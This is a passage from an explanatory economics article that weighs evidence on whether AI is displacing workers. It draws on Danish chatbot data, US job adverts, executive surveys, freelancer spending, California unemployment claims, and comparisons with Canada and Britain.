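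The Danish data also stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. Meng and Chen find in US government records that most of the extra losses among young workers in industries exposed to AI came later. The Danish study is therefore strong evidence that chatbots did not cause the early decline, but weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs in 2026.

### Firms that change jobs without cutting them

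Danish employers mostly changed the tasks people did. Of the workers who saved time with chatbots, 85% spent some of it on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Some of this work is a burden that AI created. Teachers reported having to detect homework written by chatbots, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI.

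Job adverts suggest that American employers are also rewriting jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to score the exposure of 9.4 million US adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure can fall because firms advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. If w is a job type's share of adverts and e its exposure, the change in the average is

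Σ (w_t − w_0) e_0 + Σ w_0 (e_t − e_0) + Σ (w_t − w_0)(e_t − e_0)

The three sums measure the shift between jobs, the rewriting of jobs, and the overlap. Suppose half of all job adverts are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for site managers, with an exposure of 0.2. Later, analysts make up only 40% of adverts and their exposure has dropped to 0.5. Average exposure falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The shift accounts for −0.04 of the change, rewriting for −0.05, and the overlap for +0.01.

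Since the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs advertised explain 52% of the decline in exposure to AI, and rewriting of adverts explains 39%. Adverts for senior jobs changed earlier than those for junior jobs, mainly because firms advertised a different mix of positions. This slightly supports the view that job losses have spread through the whole economy, because the changes reached experienced staff. But the method measures the mix of adverts, not their number, and part of the shift happened while higher interest rates were hurting technology and finance.

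In a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, although about 70% of firms used it (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). The survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Altiorem's *Firm data on AI*.

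Yotzov and colleagues report that the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. If the extra output came entirely from lower prices, these figures would imply a demand elasticity of about 0.6, too low for cheaper work to create jobs. Employees were more hopeful and expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

A 0.7% cut across all US payrolls would be about 1.1 million jobs, which is sizeable but smaller than the shortfall that the Burning Glass researchers say already exists. Executives may underestimate what AI will do, since they use it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. The survey also predates most of 2026's improvements in AI agents.

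Other surveys find lower adoption but similar effects on jobs. According to SIEPR, the Census Bureau finds that about 20% of US firms use AI and only 5% report any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the adoption rate depends heavily on whether a survey counts all firms equally or weights them by number of employees.

The 10% growth in headcount comes from a June 2026 study by Ramp, an expense-management company that can see what its clients spend on AI. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused the growth. The Danish pay gap is another reason for doubt. Firms that encourage chatbot use tend to be younger and more productive, and such firms often grow with or without AI, as the firms that bought Copilot did.

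### Freelancers

Firms can cut spending on freelancers without dismissing anyone, so freelance marketplaces should show the effects of AI early. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) summarises several studies that found that after ChatGPT's release, clients posted far fewer jobs in writing, coding and image creation, and freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and earnings. In one of these studies, demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or grew.

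Stevens, who works at Ramp, used the company's payment records from 2021 to 2025 to study firms that were already buying work through freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in spring 2022 bought none three years later.

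To estimate how much AI spending replaced freelance spending, Stevens grouped firms by how much they relied on the freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. Compared with the least reliant firms, the most reliant ones cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's share by 0.8 points. He estimates that the most reliant firms spent an extra three cents on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, while the next most reliant group spent an extra 30 cents.

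The three-cent figure is too precise. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, and Stevens's summary of a 20- to 25-fold saving implies four or five. The estimate also leaves out any spending on Google's or Microsoft's AI, and the cost of the staff who write the prompts and fix the results. If a marketing manager spends two hours getting a usable brochure out of a chatbot, that time costs the firm far more than the chatbot does.

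A more serious problem is that Stevens selected firms that spent unusually heavily on freelancers in one quarter. A small firm that hired freelancers to build its website in spring 2022, for example, would have spent less on them once the site was finished, with or without ChatGPT. Stevens notes that the trend may have started before ChatGPT, since the most reliant firms' spending was already unusual in late 2021. Some of the fall is therefore not due to AI.

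Replacing freelancers also can't explain most of the money that firms spend on AI. Even if all the spending that left the marketplaces had gone to AI providers, it would have made up less than a fifth of what they received. The first Remote Labor Index results, which came a month after Stevens's data end, suggest that AI couldn't do most freelancers' work at that point. Firms were probably using AI for smaller jobs, such as short texts and simple images, or doing part of the work themselves.

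Despite these problems, freelance writing and translation are among the clearest cases of displacement outside software. Several research teams, using different data, found falling demand, and the losses were in the kinds of work chatbots do well. National statistics would mostly leave out these losses, because payroll counts exclude the self-employed and most freelancers can't claim unemployment benefit.

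### Layoffs and older workers in California

If displacement spreads from beginners to experienced staff, employers will eventually have to lay people off. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) looked for such layoffs in unemployment benefit claims. Claimants choose their previous occupation from a list, and the researchers scored each occupation by β and by how much people use Claude for its tasks. They counted the top quarter of scores as high exposure.

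Researchers found no statewide surge in unemployment claims in California through May 2026. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, as measured by β, filed 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in the proportion. In October 2026, new claims from these occupations averaged about 49,800 a month, 1.3% fewer than in September, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026).

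The exceptions are college graduates, the San Francisco Bay Area and technology-heavy industries. These are the monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations:

| Month | Claims (approximate) |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 13,000 |
| July 2023 | more than 22,000 |
| May 2026 | 16,000 |

The timing fits the AI explanation poorly. Claims peaked in July 2023, when few companies had AI that could replace a graduate, then fell by about two thirds of the earlier increase while AI got much better. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of claimants' occupations started to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. The technology slump explains the peak better than AI does. It is a less convincing explanation for 2026, when claims were still above their pre-pandemic level, which Hyman and colleagues also find difficult to explain without AI.

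They found no large, disproportionate rise in claims from exposed occupations in any age group. This is weak evidence about young people, many of whom haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, but stronger evidence about people in their forties and fifties, most of whom would qualify. If employers were laying off experienced office workers in large numbers, claims in those age groups should have risen.

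To check that claims can reveal such layoffs, the researchers looked at six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from these firms held steady at about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks. The data would therefore pick up large layoffs, although workers who leave with a good severance package or find a new job quickly may never claim. The check doesn't show that AI caused these six layoffs, because the researchers relied on company statements and press coverage for the cause.

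### Canada and Britain

Canadian office workers use the same AI tools as Americans, but their industries have grown. Carmichael (2026) reports in *If an AI jobs apocalypse is coming, we're not seeing it* that employment in professional, scientific and technical services grew 6.8% from March 2023 to May 2026, compared with 4.5% for all jobs and 1.3% in goods production. The employment rate of Canadians aged 15 to 24 was well below its 2023 level but had mostly been rising in 2026.

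The comparison with Canada gives reason to doubt that AI explains most of the American shortfall. The comparison is imperfect, because professional services are only part of white-collar work and Canadian firms may have adopted AI more slowly. Professional services also grew in the US in the year to October 2026.

Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, told Carmichael that computers once eliminated about as many clerical jobs as American manufacturing later lost to competition from China. Few people noticed, because the losses were spread across the economy and clerks could find other work nearby. He meant this as reassurance, but it also means that broad displacement could continue for years without causing a recognisable crisis.

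According to SIEPR, Klein Teeselink found that hiring of young workers in British jobs exposed to AI had weakened since 2022, much as in the US. Similar declines in Britain, Denmark and the US make it less likely that the cause is purely American, such as the change in how US companies deduct research costs. They don't rule out higher interest rates or remote work, which affected all three countries.

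### What would count as broad displacement

Broad displacement should leave traces that a hiring freeze for beginners would not. The table lists five, with the evidence to late 2026.

| Expected finding | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rises faster in exposed occupations than in others | No |
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations lose ground | No clear gap in ADP's data |
| Benefit claims from exposed occupations rise in most regions and industries | No, only among graduates, in the Bay Area and in technology-heavy industries |
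| Employers that use AI shrink relative to similar employers that don't | Not in Denmark by the end of 2024; US firms that bought Copilot because of a contract review hired fewer technical staff |
| White-collar employment falls while other employment grows | Yes, since April 2023 |

Of these findings, the fall in white-collar employment also has the most possible causes other than AI. It would become much stronger evidence of AI's effect if the shortfall kept growing while interest rates fell, and if it grew fastest at employers that use AI heavily. Losses among workers in their forties would be stronger evidence still, because remote work and a weak graduate job market don't explain those well.
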